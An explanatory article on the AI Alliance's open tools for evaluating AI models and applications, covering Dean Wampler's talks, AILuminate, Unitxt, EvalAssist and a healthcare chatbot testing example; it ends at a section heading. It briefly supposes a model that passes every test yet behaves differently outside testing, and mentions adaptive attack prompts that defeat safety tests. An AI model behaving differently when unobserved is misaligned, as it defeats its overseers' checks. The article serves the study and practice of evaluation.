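# Dean Wampler and the AI Alliance's open tools for evaluating open AI models

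## Why open models need open testing: Wampler's case, 2023 to 2024

Dean Wampler is a software engineer and author at IBM Research. He is Head of Technology for the AI Alliance, a coalition of companies, universities and non-profit organisations that promotes open artificial intelligence. He has co-led the coalition's work on trust and safety, and he helps maintain its project for a shared set of free tools to test downloadable AI models. In 2024 he explained why these models need such tools in several talks and in a blog post with two colleagues.

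### The AI Alliance and Wampler's roles

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance on 5 December 2023 with more than 50 founding members and collaborators. Its launch statement listed chip makers such as AMD and Intel, scientific bodies such as CERN and NASA, more than a dozen universities, and Hugging Face, the company that runs the best-known public repository of open models. The list also included MLCommons, a non-profit that builds industry benchmarks, and Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society on AI policy. In an interview for Intel's *What is the AI Alliance?*, Dave Nielsen of IBM said the Alliance had 55 member organisations at launch and more than 106 by late summer 2024.

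The first of the six aims in the launch statement was to build resources for testing, including benchmarks, evaluation standards and tools, and a catalogue of vetted safety tools. The founders were less clear about what "open" meant. In *Meta and IBM’s new AI Alliance wants to redefine the ‘open’ debate*, Lazzaro (2023) reported for Fortune that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were absent, and that Sriram Raghavan of IBM declined to define "open" for the Alliance because a working group would have to do that. She also noted that researchers had called Meta's open-source claim for its Llama 2 model "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest", and raised the possibility that the effort might favour incumbents.

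In early 2024 the AI Alliance set up its first two working groups. One of them, for safety and trust tooling, was to establish "a definitive set of benchmarking capabilities" for models and applications. The AI Alliance lists Joe Spisak of Meta and Wampler as co-leads of its *Trust & Safety Working Group*, apparently the same group under a shorter name. It names Wampler and Jonathan Bnayahu, also of IBM Research, as maintainers of the evaluations project that grew out of the group. Much of what the group published is collective work, so the best sources for Wampler's own views are the talks and posts under his name.

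Wampler came to the subject from data engineering. According to *Dean Wampler*, his O'Reilly author page, he led a team at Lightbend that built systems for processing data as it arrives, worked at Anyscale on Ray (software that spreads a computation over many machines), and worked on Domino Data Lab's data science platform. He then led engineering for a research platform at IBM. His books include *Programming Scala*, and he has a doctorate in physics, according to the machine-learning conference MLconf. His argument reflects his software engineering background, comparing two ways of shipping a product.

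### A small example

Suppose a credit union wants a chat assistant that answers its members' questions about lost cards and disputed charges. It starts from an open model, which is one whose weights (the numbers set during training) anyone may download and run, though the training data and code often aren't released. An employee types a question about a stolen card and checks whether the answer is right and whether the model asks for a PIN, which it never should. This check is an evaluation, which the working group's first documentation, the AI Alliance's *Trust and Safety Evaluations* (2024), describes as measuring how a model or system responds to inputs.

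If the employee writes 200 such questions, sets a rule for marking the answers and puts the same questions to every candidate model, she has a benchmark. A model that gets 150 right scores 75 per cent, and one that gets 160 right scores 80 per cent. If she publishes the scores in a ranked table, she has a leaderboard, and other credit unions may use it to choose a model without running their own tests.

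### "AI in the Open"

Wampler made his case at an AI Camp event in Chicago in February 2024. *AI in the Open* (Wampler, 2024) begins with ordinary open-source software. A Python project has code that does the job and code that tests and packages it. The project's owner runs the quality checks and puts the package in a trusted repository, from which users install it. Anyone who doubts the package can read its source or scan it for vulnerabilities.

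He then draws the same pipeline for a model. Programmers write less code, mostly to tell a software library how to carry out the training. Training replaces the build step, taking in a very large body of filtered text and producing a file of numbers. The model's makers may test their code at this stage, but the essential testing comes later, when the model produces answers. Somebody then tunes the model by training it further on material from one field or on human ratings of its answers, and stores the tuned version, possibly in a different repository.

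Nobody can read a model's file of numbers the way a programmer reads the source code of ordinary software, and Wampler calls it a black box. He says that builders who call a model "open" usually mean they place no restrictions on its use, and they rarely release the code and data that went into it. Users therefore have to rely partly on the builder's reputation, but Wampler asks them to also test the model's behaviour aggressively, before and after tuning, even when that reputation is good.

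Models need testing after tuning because tuning changes their test results. The builder's measurements come from a different model from the one the user will run. Wampler expects this to be the normal situation. He says small models generalise less well than large ones, but cost much less and are easy to tune until they are good enough for one application. In a later talk, *Where Is AI Headed?*, Wampler (2024) added that few organisations train a model from scratch, and most pick an open one and tune it.

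Developers build their tests on the expectation that the same input will give the same output. A generative model may instead answer one prompt in many ways, a further complication that Wampler mentions in Chicago and develops in the later talk. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. This variation makes it hard for a developer who replaces one model with another to tell whether the new one is better or whether something that used to work has stopped working, and one run of the credit union's 200 questions would not be enough to find out.

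This is a sound argument for testing, but it supports openness less directly than the talk's title suggests. Readable training data would help with some worries, such as the hate speech and copyrighted content Wampler names, but reading the data does not tell anyone how the trained model will answer a new question. Open training data did not make OLMo safe, for example. MLCommons included OLMo, which comes from a non-profit it trusts, in the first results of AILuminate, its safety benchmark. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) explain in *AILUMINATE* that the model, which is older and less optimised for safety, served as a control to show how difficult the benchmark is.

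The black-box argument applies even more strongly to closed models, since their users don't have the model file. With open weights, a user can test the same version as often as necessary, on private hardware, with questions that nobody else sees. Nielsen made a similar point when he told Intel that some companies need to test and run a model themselves, sometimes because the law requires their data to stay in one country.

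### A narrow idea of alignment

Wampler's Chicago talk gives "alignment" as the purpose of tuning, and a footnote on the slide defines it as output that "aligns with user goals and doesn't include objectionable content". AI safety researchers commonly use the word more broadly, to include whether a system reliably pursues what people intend, even during long tasks and when nobody is checking. Wampler's definition covers only the text a model produces, so a model could meet it on every test question and still behave differently outside the test.

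Wampler widened the definition within months. His *Issues Blocking AI Adoption* (Wampler, 2024), presented on 6 August 2024 at a New York conference on decentralised technology, listed usefulness for the user's goals, security, factual correctness, and freedom from bias, objectionable speech and copyrighted material. He called alignment the hardest problem blocking wider use. The working group's guide, the AI Alliance's *Introduction to Trust and Safety*, goes further, quoting the research group EleutherAI on consistency with human values and goals.

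Even the August list consists of properties of results, so each item on it can become a test. The right test also depends on the application. In *Where Is AI Headed?* Wampler accepts invented facts from a tool for writing stories but rejects them from a customer service chatbot or a medical classifier. If he is right, a single score for a model's factual accuracy cannot meet the needs of developers of both kinds of application.

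### The call for proposals

That idea is central to *Evaluation of Generative AI – What's ultimately our goal?*, a post on the Alliance's blog by Spisak, Wampler and Bnayahu. The post is undated, but the Alliance's *Blog & Articles* list places it above an item about an event on 15 May 2024, so it probably dates from the middle of that year.

The three writers start with two well-known academic benchmarks. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of multiple-choice questions from dozens of school and university subjects, and HellaSwag asks a model to pick the sensible continuation of a short passage. They write that how a score on either translates into performance in an application is unclear and "certainly non-linear". A few more points on MMLU may not make the credit union's assistant any better at handling disputed charges.

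Developers nonetheless begin with such scores. According to the post, they open a leaderboard, sort by the metric, see which of the top models will fit on a rented machine, and build a prototype. The post then reviews existing leaderboards. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard and Stanford's HELM rank models mostly on academic benchmarks, and the writers report a "stage of disillusionment" among developers about how those ranks compare with real performance. On Berkeley's Chatbot Arena, members of the public judge two anonymous models side by side, which the writers think comes closer to real use. Artificial Analysis compares cost and speed as well as quality. The Enterprise Scenarios leaderboard, which tested tasks from finance and law, is nearest to what the writers call for, but they noted that it lacked competing models.

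As a remedy, Spisak and colleagues propose writing the evaluation first, much as a product manager normally writes a requirements document before the engineers build anything. Developers would decide what success in the application looks like, turn that into a test, then work backwards to the safety measures and the mixture of training data needed to pass it. Spisak and colleagues admit that the comparison is imperfect, because nobody can specify in advance the abilities that emerge only in training. They also leave open how far back a developer must go, though they are confident that later training stages can change a good deal, such as which languages a model can use.

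A separate problem is that specialists in chemical or nuclear weapons have no central place to collect their ideas about dangerous model behaviour and do not work with the people who build models. According to the post, the open community also has no common place to test its models against a growing list of potential harms. A company like Meta can have its security specialists and model builders work together, which a university group that releases a model usually cannot do.

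The post ends with a request for proposals, inviting academics, start-ups and large companies to submit evaluations. Topics include cybersecurity, leaks of personal data, weapons acquisition, political bias, multilingual performance, and advice in law, finance and medicine. The Alliance would publicise the proposals it selected and intended to support some with resources, though the post specifies no amount.

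It also sets a limit: "The goal is NOT to create a standard for model evaluations". The group would gather as many evaluations as possible and help bring a subset into MLCommons's standards work. This aim is more modest than the evaluation standards in the launch statement or the "definitive set" of early 2024. The retreat is sensible, because a group that wants to discover new tests in every field should not also have to decide which of them everybody must use.

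The post relies on experience rather than measurements, and its writers work for two companies that release open models and would gain from a shared place to test them. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) has since supported its main claim. It argues that leaderboards, benchmarks and audits together cannot give assurances about performance in different domains or for different groups of users, partly because benchmark results often don't carry over when the data or the domain changes. The paper also presents an argument rather than an experiment, but it comes from outside the working group.

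### Open tools and hidden questions

In his 2024 texts, Wampler asks his New York audience whether a few entities should control AI technology, complains that models are opaque, and tells users to test for themselves. He does not argue in these talks or in the post against all proprietary testing, nor does he claim that a company's private tests are worthless or that every test question should be public. A case for transparency in testing has to be inferred from his remarks, and it differs for the software that runs a test, the questions in it, and the resulting scores.

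Public test questions can end up in a model's training data, a well-known problem called test-set contamination. Suppose the credit union posts its 200 questions and their answers on its website, and a company that collects web pages uses them to train its next model. The new model might score 95 per cent where the old one scored 75, without any better understanding of disputed charges. Contamination can happen by accident, but a developer can also train on the public questions deliberately to rank higher on a leaderboard.

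MLCommons designed AILuminate around this danger. The benchmark measures how often a chatbot gives an unacceptable answer to prompts in 12 categories of hazard, among them violent crime, self-harm, privacy and unqualified medical or legal advice. Contractors wrote the prompts, and MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 at random from the same pool, with 1,000 per category in each. Developers can practise on one set; the other decides the grade. Because both come from one pool, a model that does much better on the practice set has probably learned that set and not the behaviour. MLCommons also holds prompts in reserve that it can rotate into the official set. Its arrangements for disclosure are mixed:

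| Part of AILuminate | Access |
|---|---|
| ModelBench, the software that sends the prompts and records the answers | Public |
| One tenth of the practice prompts (about 1,200) | Public |
| The rest of the practice prompts | On request |
| The 12,000 official prompts | Confidential |
| The choice of models that grade the answers, and the rule that combines their verdicts | Confidential |
| The grades | Public |

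The grader is kept hidden because a developer who had a copy could build it into the product as a filter, block every answer it would mark down, and get a perfect score for a system that was not perfectly safe.

However, secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the grader, on which every system's score depends. The score is the percentage of a system's answers that the grader marks as unsafe. MLCommons divides this by the score of a reference built from the two best-scoring small open models. A ratio of 0.5 or less earns "Very Good", and a ratio of 3 or more earns "Poor". If the reference fails on 2 per cent of prompts, a system that fails on 1 per cent is rated "Very Good" and one that fails on 6 per cent is rated "Poor". "Excellent" requires an absolute rate of no more than 0.1 per cent, or 12 answers in 12,000. Ghosh and colleagues report that the grader's mistakes are the largest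 source of error they have observed, that it marks many safe answers as unsafe, and that the margin of error for one system can span several grades. The same bias affects the reference models' scores, which reduces its effect.

Participants in an October 2024 workshop that Partnership on AI held with MLCommons took a similar view of the questions. According to Partnership on AI's *AI Safety in Practice*, they discussed keeping part of a test set "held back" so that developers could not over-train to the public part. Because MLCommons co-hosted the workshop, this is hardly independent confirmation. However, *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations*, from the closed laboratory Anthropic, makes the same complaint, noting that solutions to tests of hacking skill are often readily accessible online. None of these sources measures how far contamination inflates scores, but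 the mechanism is clear enough to justify precautions.

The objection is much stronger against public questions than against public software, because an open tool can run private questions. With AILuminate, for example, anyone may inspect ModelBench, but the official prompts stay hidden. The Alliance planned for this use too, with evaluation suites that users could download into their own infrastructure. The credit union could use the public software to test an open model on its own machine, with 200 questions that it has shown to nobody. To test a closed model, it would have to send the questions to the vendor's servers, which MLCommons lists as one way a benchmark can fail.

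Even when the questions are hidden, a fixed list tests only what is on it, and a determined attacker adapts. Ghosh and colleagues describe a preliminary study by the company PRISM Eval in which software rewrote its prompts in response to the model, raising their success rate from 8 to 78 per cent in fewer than five steps. Open tools have an advantage here because testers can change them to attack in new ways.

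A private score, however, is convincing mainly to the person who ran the test. The credit union can act on its own result, but a second credit union can't check it, and a model builder could choose private questions that its model answers well. The working group also wanted public leaderboards for open models. These require testing every model on the same questions under the same conditions, and someone the builders trust has to keep the questions.

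## The shared evaluation stack: its design and parts, 2024 to 2025

Private testing and fair public comparison are easier when everyone runs the same software. The Alliance's trust and safety working group set out to assemble that software from existing open-source tools and published its first documentation, version 0.1.0, on 12 October 2024. The AI Alliance lists the whole group as the author and does not specify what Wampler contributed.

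### Four parts and four kinds of user

The group started from four gaps. Good taxonomies (ordered lists of things to test for) existed for risks and harms, but other concerns had no standard taxonomy. Only some of the listed concerns had evaluators, the Alliance's word for software that carries out a single evaluation. Users needed leaderboards they could arrange around the benchmarks relevant to them, and a recommended set of open-source tools for running the tests, especially at inference time, when a trained model is producing answers.

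Each gap became one part of the project: a taxonomy, evaluators, leaderboards and a "reference stack" of tools. In February 2025 the Alliance named the project the Trust and Safety Evaluations Initiative (TSEI) and presented it at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The AI Alliance's *Announcing the Trust and Safety Evaluations Initiative (TSEI)* describes how a developer would search a leaderboard for evaluations that matter to her, see how popular open models perform on them, and download the evaluations she chose, already configured to run on the reference stack in her own environment. The Alliance wanted this to be very easy for developers with little experience of evaluation.

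The credit union's employee is such a developer, and she may not know which risks matter most for a financial assistant. The AI Alliance's overview slides, *Trust and Safety Evaluations Initiative* (12 March 2025), list the questions she would have, including where a non-expert should start and how to test private models and applications. The planned taxonomy would combine existing work, including MLCommons's AILuminate, IBM's Risk Atlas, and two families of models that detect harmful text, IBM's Granite Guardian and Meta's Llama Guard. It would also cover usefulness, performance and industry-specific concerns.

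The AI Alliance's *User Personae and Their Needs* names four kinds of user: model builders, software vendors that sell AI as a service, application developers, and researchers who work on evaluation itself. It gives them six shared needs:

- to share benchmark results and compare them, if necessary within one industry;
- to share datasets and evaluators in a reusable form;
- to run evaluations easily, in public or in private;
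- to publish results on a leaderboard;
- to share practical knowledge;
- to adopt a set of tools that makes all this easier.

Four of the six concern sharing or publishing, so they suit researchers and model builders better than a credit union that wants to keep its 200 questions secret. The credit union mainly needs the third.

### One stack, many evaluators

The stack's central design choice is to separate the software that runs tests from the tests themselves. According to the AI Alliance's *Evaluation Platform Reference Stack*, the stack is not tied to any particular kind of measurement, and evaluators plug into it. The stack runs them consistently, combines and reports their results, keeps logs and recovers from errors. A set of evaluators can make up a benchmark. The credit union could add an evaluator that looks for requests for a PIN without rewriting anything else.

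The Alliance intended this arrangement to serve both public leaderboards, which it planned to host on Hugging Face, and private installations for confidential models. It also wanted the same stack to work offline and online. Before launch, the credit union would send its 200 questions to several candidate models and compare the scores. After launch, an evaluator would check replies to real members and might block any that asked for a PIN. The Alliance says only that each deployment would need suitable scaling and hardening.

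Some evaluators that work offline cannot be used online. An evaluator that compares each reply with an answer key can score the 200 questions, but it is useless after launch because members' live questions don't come with correct answers. An evaluator that looks for a PIN request or hate speech can work both offline and online. The stack can therefore reuse its machinery across the two settings more easily than its tests.

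### The harness and Unitxt

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built the Language Model Evaluation Harness in 2021. An evaluation harness sends test items to a model, collects the answers and computes the scores. This one has two kinds of replaceable part, as Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues explain in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024). A task contains the data, the prompt and the scoring rules, and a model connection passes requests to a particular model. With a common interface between them, a group with 100 tasks and 50 models needs 150 parts, whereas it might otherwise have to write code for 5,000 pairings.

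Every task uses one or more of three basic requests to a model: the probability it assigns to a given answer after a given prompt, the probability it assigns to a whole text, or text it generates freely. The harness also reports a standard error for most scores and can save each individual answer, so a tester can look for mistakes behind an average. EleutherAI still maintains the harness. EleutherAI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness* (2026) records version 0.4.12, released on 11 May 2026.

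The Alliance recommends the harness for both leaderboards and runtime evaluation. Biderman and colleagues, however, describe it as research infrastructure for running benchmarks on models. Checking live replies is a different task, so the harness's success with benchmarks is weak evidence that it would work well at runtime.

Unitxt, a library from IBM Research, defines what the harness will run. *Unitxt* (Bandel, Perlitz and colleagues, 2024) describes an evaluation as a set of components that users can recombine into a complete "recipe". A "card" specifies the data source and how to arrange the data for a task. The task sets the input and output fields and the metrics. A template turns each item into a written prompt and later cleans up the reply, while a format adds what a particular model needs, such as a system prompt (standing instructions) or worked examples. Optional extensions can,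 for example, add spelling mistakes to test how they affect a model's performance.

A recipe is declarative, meaning that its author names components and settings, and Unitxt's own code carries out the evaluation. The AI Alliance values this because users can run a stranger's evaluator without running the stranger's code. The credit union, for example, could try a fraud test from an unfamiliar author.

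The protection is limited because a harmless recipe can still point to a harmful dataset. Red Hat's OpenShift AI platform, a commercial product that combines the harness with Unitxt, is an example. According to its manual, *Evaluating AI systems*, users can supply a custom card as plain structured text. The platform blocks internet access and downloaded code by default, but administrators can allow both because some models and datasets need code to prepare them.

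### From two questions to a score

Unitxt's package page includes a complete example with only two questions. It goes through these steps:

1. The data consists of two pairs: "What is the capital of Texas?" with the answer "Austin", and "What is the color of the sky?" with the answer "Blue".
2. The task declares that questions, answers and predictions are all text, and that the metric is accuracy.
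3. The template places the instruction "Answer the following question." with each question and sets a rule for converting text to lower case before scoring.
4. The format arranges the prompt for a chat model.
5. A small open model, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, replies with no more than 32 tokens (pieces of words) per question.
6. The metric compares the replies with the correct answers and reports a score for each question and for the whole set.

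Suppose the model outputs "Austin" and "The sky is blue." The first answer matches after conversion to lower case. The second is true but doesn't exactly match "blue", so accuracy is 50 per cent. If the tester changes the instruction to require one word and the model now outputs "Blue", accuracy rises to 100 per cent, even though the model hasn't changed.

Biderman and colleagues say the "Key Problem" of language model evaluation is that the same idea can be written in many ways, and the best tools for recognising that two sentences mean the same thing are the language models being tested. Testers can avoid this problem with multiple-choice questions, but these are less like ordinary use. They can also pay experts to mark the answers or use another model to do it.

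To use its own test, the credit union would replace the two pairs with its own 200 and choose a less strict metric. It could keep the result in a private catalogue, which Unitxt supports alongside the public one. Stanford's HELM, a testing framework as well as a leaderboard, added support for Unitxt in September 2024. In *Advancing Customizable Benchmarking in HELM via Unitxt Integration*, Mai, Bandel and colleagues counted more than 24 tasks, 400 datasets, 200 prompt templates and 80 metrics in the public catalogue. Adding them more than doubled the number of datasets available in HELM. A copy of Unitxt's introductory file stored in January 2026 lists 68 tasks, 3,254 datasets, 357 prompts and 584 metrics.

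These totals probably exaggerate the variety, because a single benchmark may account for many entries. Unitxt, for example, has a separate card for the engineering questions in MMLU-Pro, a large benchmark. The totals are also a poor measure of coverage. In early 2024, Bandel and colleagues listed gaps in languages, specialised tasks and metrics for freely written answers. The last gap would affect a credit union's assistant, which writes its answers freely.

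### Why small differences change scores

The best technical reason for sharing this infrastructure is that two teams can run the "same" benchmark and get very different results. Biderman and colleagues demonstrate this on the harder part of ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. In the first method, called cloze, the model sees only the question, and the harness checks which of the possible answers it finds most probable. In the second, the model sees all the options with letters beside them and has to choose a letter. The questions and models are the same in both columns:

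| Model | Cloze | Answer letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% |

Mistral-7B scores 22 points higher with the letter method than with the cloze method, while Falcon-7B scores 14 points lower. Falcon's letter score is about what guessing would give on four-option questions, although its cloze score shows that it can do better. Mixtral beats Mistral under either method. But if Mixtral's builders had published its cloze score (56.7) and Mistral's builders its letter score (72.4), a reader comparing the two would have picked the weaker model.

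Readers could not have seen the effect of a different prompt from the error bars. The 95 per cent confidence intervals in this experiment are all under 3 points either side because they measure only the uncertainty from having a limited number of questions. Reading the two builders' papers might not help either, since Biderman and colleagues report that published prompts are often incorrect, or tidied up for human readers until they no longer match the code.

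The choice of harness can affect a score as much as the choice of prompt. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites two published MMLU scores for Meta's LLaMA 65B, 63.7 and 48.8, which differ because they came from different harnesses. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, more than two dozen harnesses exist, and results on nominally identical tests can differ by up to 20 percentage points. If the credit union's two candidate models were 5 points apart, a 20-point discrepancy between harnesses would hide the difference.

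Shared software removes much of this variation. EleutherAI's *Evaluating LLMs* explains that the harness lets researchers give different models exactly the same inputs through the same code. Each task also has a version number, which goes up when a change affects the scoring. Unitxt extends the idea by putting the prompt, instructions and examples into a recipe that people can share. Mai and colleagues say that the same recipe reproduces the exact prompts in several frameworks.

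Even then, reruns do not always match the original results. Batzner and colleagues repeated 14 HELM benchmarks on three models and compared the results item by item with Stanford's official records. In one benchmark, the same recipe selected different examples because the data software had changed the order of the rows. In another, the official record contained empty answers from one family of models, and these were scored as zero, while the new run produced text. A usable record therefore has to include the recipe, the software versions and how the model was served.

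In a study of evaluation software, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced 36.2 per cent of problems in setting up evaluations to incompatible environments or broken outside dependencies, and 25.9 per cent of problems in scoring to errors in algorithms. A stack made of several projects has more dependencies that can break. A scoring error in a shared harness would give all its users the same wrong number, though outsiders can find the error because the code is open.

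Consistent measurement does not make a benchmark worth running. Biderman and colleagues say they designed the harness to make measurements consistent whether or not a test is valid, meaning that its scores track something in the real world. The 2024 blog post complained that MMLU scores give little information about application performance, and that would still be true if every laboratory ran MMLU identically.

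### Criteria and traces

Answer keys do not work well when many answers could be good, such as when grading how politely an assistant refuses a request. One alternative is LLM as a judge, in which one language model grades another's answers. The AI Alliance's *Deployment of the Reference Stack Components* recommends EvalAssist, an IBM tool, for writing such evaluations.

*EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Daly and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to use the tool. In direct assessment, the user writes a criterion and a set of possible verdicts, and the judge chooses one verdict for each answer. In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better answer in each pair, and the tool ranks all the answers by how often they win. This takes N(N−1)/2 comparisons for N answers, so five answers need ten. With general-purpose judges, EvalAssist prompts for a written assessment, then for a verdict based on it,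 and also produces a short explanation for the user.

The tool repeats each judgement with the options in a different order. If the verdict changes, it warns the user of positional bias, the tendency of some judges to favor whatever comes first or last. A judge can also be consistently wrong, so users can enter the verdicts they expect on a small sample, see where the judge disagrees, and revise the criterion before exporting it to Unitxt for a larger run.

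More than 700 people inside IBM had used EvalAssist by the time of the paper. In the user studies, some people wrote criteria that fitted a single example too closely, and others wrote vague criteria that the judge had to interpret. Inexperienced developers, the people TSEI was mainly meant to help, are likely to have the same difficulty.

The last component, Arize Phoenix, is an open-source platform that records what an AI application does, so that a developer can trace a bad reply back through the steps that led to it. It is the least settled choice in the stack. The AI Alliance lists it as "Arize Phoenix or other TBD toolkit", since many companies already have their own monitoring tools, and according to the deployment guide, an example connecting Phoenix to the other components is still in preparation.

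### Gaps in the stack and IBM's influence

The Alliance concedes that some evaluators won't use Unitxt and some won't run on the harness. It hopes the stack will become popular enough for evaluation teams to adopt it. Until they do, the stack restricts how a test is written, though not what it measures. AILuminate, which the taxonomy was supposed to include, runs on its own software, ModelBench. A developer who wants to use AILuminate's practice prompts alongside Unitxt tests may need two systems unless somebody writes a bridge between them. Such a bridge can be small. Bandel and colleagues needed only 30 lines of code to connect Unitxt to the harness.

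IBM's position raises a different concern. Unitxt and EvalAssist both come from IBM Research, Wampler's employer. The deployment guide's Unitxt examples come from the community around IBM's Granite models, and one uses Granite as the judge. Both project maintainers also work for IBM, though the AI Alliance promises more maintainers in *Join This Initiative!* IBM also owns Red Hat, whose product contains the same pairing of harness and Unitxt, so IBM would benefit commercially if that pairing became the usual choice.

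The tools may still be good choices. The harness came from EleutherAI and already ran Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, so IBM's interests aren't needed to explain its selection. Unitxt had some outside support, since Stanford's team added it to HELM a month before the Alliance's first documentation appeared. However, two of the four people who announced that integration worked at IBM. Unitxt also works with other companies' models.

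Unitxt has a weaker claim than EleutherAI's harness to being a "de-facto standard", as the Alliance calls it. When Batzner and colleagues wrote converters for three widely used evaluation frameworks, they chose HELM, the harness and Inspect AI, from the UK AI Security Institute. Hostility to IBM does not explain the choice, since several people behind the project work at IBM Research and two of them helped create Unitxt. The comparison is imperfect because Unitxt is a library that works inside such frameworks. But the Alliance does not compare Unitxt with alternatives in its description of the stack, and publishing a comparison would be the simplest way to address the suspicion that IBM's tools had an advantage.

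### A standard for tools

A later site, the AI Alliance's *The Evaluation Reference Stack*, states the aim of providing a "de-facto standard, easy-to-use platform to run evaluations of all kinds". This is consistent with the 2024 post, although Spisak and colleagues said there that they did not want to create a standard for model evaluations. They were referring to the content of tests, and in the same passage they promised to develop reliable tools that give repeatable results. The stack is about those tools, and two banks can use the same harness even if they disagree completely about what a safe assistant is.

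The later site also says that no real standards are in wide use among implementers, whereas the earlier description of the stack called its tools de facto standards already. The later wording better fits the evidence of two dozen harnesses, and it implies that the Alliance had yet to establish a standard.

However, tools influence the content of evaluations. Biderman and colleagues deliberately build good practice into the harness's defaults because users tend to follow them, and the ARC results show how much a default prompt can affect scores. A credit union with no evaluation expert will probably start with the tests, templates and metrics in the catalogue. If the stack succeeded, the people who maintain those defaults would considerably influence what developers measure, even without setting an official standard.

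## From testing models to testing applications, 2025 to 2026

A shared harness can show the credit union how several models score on its 200 questions. Its members, however, will use an application that combines the model with login pages, databases and fixed rules. Wampler turned his attention to such applications from late 2024. In September of that year, Wampler (2024) called the automated testing of probabilistic systems "dang hard" in *Can We Make Model Alignment a Software Engineering Process?*. In *How Can We Test Enterprise AI Applications?*, an undated post probably from late 2025, he recalls that he joined the trust and safety work because businesses would not widely adopt AI they couldn't trust. He then realised that most enterprise developers, himself included, did not know how to test an application with a generative model in it.

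Wampler started a guide to the problem, *Achieving Confidence in Enterprise AI Applications*, and announced version 0.2.0 in the post. The guide has since become the AI Alliance's *Testing Generative AI Agent Applications*. The post and the talks are under Wampler's name, but the Alliance publishes the guide as a group project and describes it as unfinished.

The difficulty, which Wampler had raised in 2024, is that a model may answer the same prompt in different ways. In *Generative AI*, a talk he gave on 24 January, Wampler (2025) contrasts this with sin(π), which an ordinary program computes identically every time. (He and the guide both give the value as −1, but the correct value is 0.) Developers already cope with some exceptions, such as database records that change between two readings, but these are usually at the edge of a program. The AI Alliance's *Testing Problems Caused by Generative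 AI Nondeterminism* points out that a generative model is often the reason the application exists. It also reports that Adrian Cockcroft, formerly of Netflix, told Wampler of similar trouble there around 2008, when every customer saw different film recommendations.

General benchmarks don't fill the gap because, as the 2024 blog post argued, their scores poorly predict performance in a particular application. Other organizations were also turning to application testing. The *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation has a summary headed "From Model Safety to Application Reliability", and the country's media regulator, IMDA, has published a starter kit for testing applications built on language models.

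### Isolating the model

Wampler's first step is to reduce the part of the application that needs a new kind of test. The developer puts the model behind an interface, a narrow piece of code through which every request passes. During ordinary tests she replaces the model with a test double, a stand-in that always returns a prepared reply. The credit union's double might return "stolen card", and a test could then check that the application freezes the card and displays the right telephone number. A failure would point to the ordinary code, since the double's reply never varies.

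The interface can also restrict what the model returns, for example to a few permitted labels. Wampler recommends checking the output with a conventional tool where one can do the job, such as a compiler for generated code, a planning engine for a plan, or a simulator for a physical process. He concedes that none of this tests how the model responds to people, and that the randomness returns in the final tests of the whole product.

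He proposes testing the model's behaviour with unit benchmarks, which have a very narrow scope. Like a unit test in ordinary software, a unit benchmark checks one small piece of behaviour, but it uses many questions and returns a percentage instead of a yes or no. The AI Alliance's *Unit Benchmarks* extends the idea to integration benchmarks, which test whether components work together, and acceptance benchmarks, which test a complete use of the product from end to end.

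### The healthcare chatbot

The guide's running example is a chatbot through which patients contact a doctor's office. The Alliance chose it as a worst case and forbids its use in real care. Patients can ask for a repeat prescription in many ways, but every such request needs the same response, so the model only has to return the label "refill" and the name of the medicine, if the patient gave one. Ordinary code then sends a prewritten reply. If the label is "emergency", the reply tells the patient to call 911. The label "other" covers everything else. In his conference talk *Lessons Learned Writing Unit Tests for Chatbots*, Wampler (2026) suggests that a first version could just classify each message and pass it to the right person or system.

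This is the best idea in the guide because it turns an open-ended conversation into a question with a checkable answer. A test can compare the returned label with the expected one in a line of code. But the fixed reply guarantees only the wording. If the model labels a message about chest pain as a refill request, the patient gets a reply about refills, which is dangerous. The classifier also returns only one label, so a patient who asks for more pills and mentions trouble breathing may get help with only one of them. The Alliance leaves messages with several requests as an exercise for the reader.

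To build the unit benchmarks, the developer asks a model to write the test items. The prompt for emergencies contains 16 sample messages, such as "I have a sharp pain in my chest", and requests at least 100 question-and-answer pairs. Each answer contains a label, a placeholder for the medicine and a body part. The Alliance calls 100 an arbitrary number and suggests anything from tens of pairs for simple behaviour to thousands for complex behaviour. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters rarely produced 100 pairs, while OpenAI's larger gpt-oss:20b produced more than 100.

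A model then grades every pair from 1 (bad) to 5 (great), with reasons. The contributors tried four open models with between 1.7 and 20 billion parameters, but the AI Alliance's *The Healthcare ChatBot Example Application and Exercises* prints ratings only for a run with gpt-oss:20b:

| Items written for | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 0 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 168 | 191 |
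| Prescription refills | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 108 | 108 |
| Other questions | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 168 | 173 |
| All | 2 | 6 | 7 | 13 | 444 | 472 |

The judge model gave the top rating to 94 per cent of the pairs. Of the 28 lower ratings, 23 were for emergencies, because it classed some of the messages as ambiguous or not urgent. These ratings measure the quality of the test items, not how often the chatbot labels a patient's message correctly. They are also weak evidence of that quality, because the contributors, for simplicity, used gpt-oss:20b both to write the items and to grade them.

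The last steps are to connect the benchmark to the automated test suite and to decide what score passes. The Alliance still lists the connection to PyTest, a common testing tool for Python, as work to do. Cost is one obstacle, because a full run of 100 unit benchmarks with 100 items each needs 10,000 model calls. The Alliance suggests running only the relevant benchmarks after each small change, and perhaps using a smaller model during development. A pass from the smaller model is poor evidence about the larger one, so the acceptance tests need to use the model that customers will get.

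### What score counts as a pass

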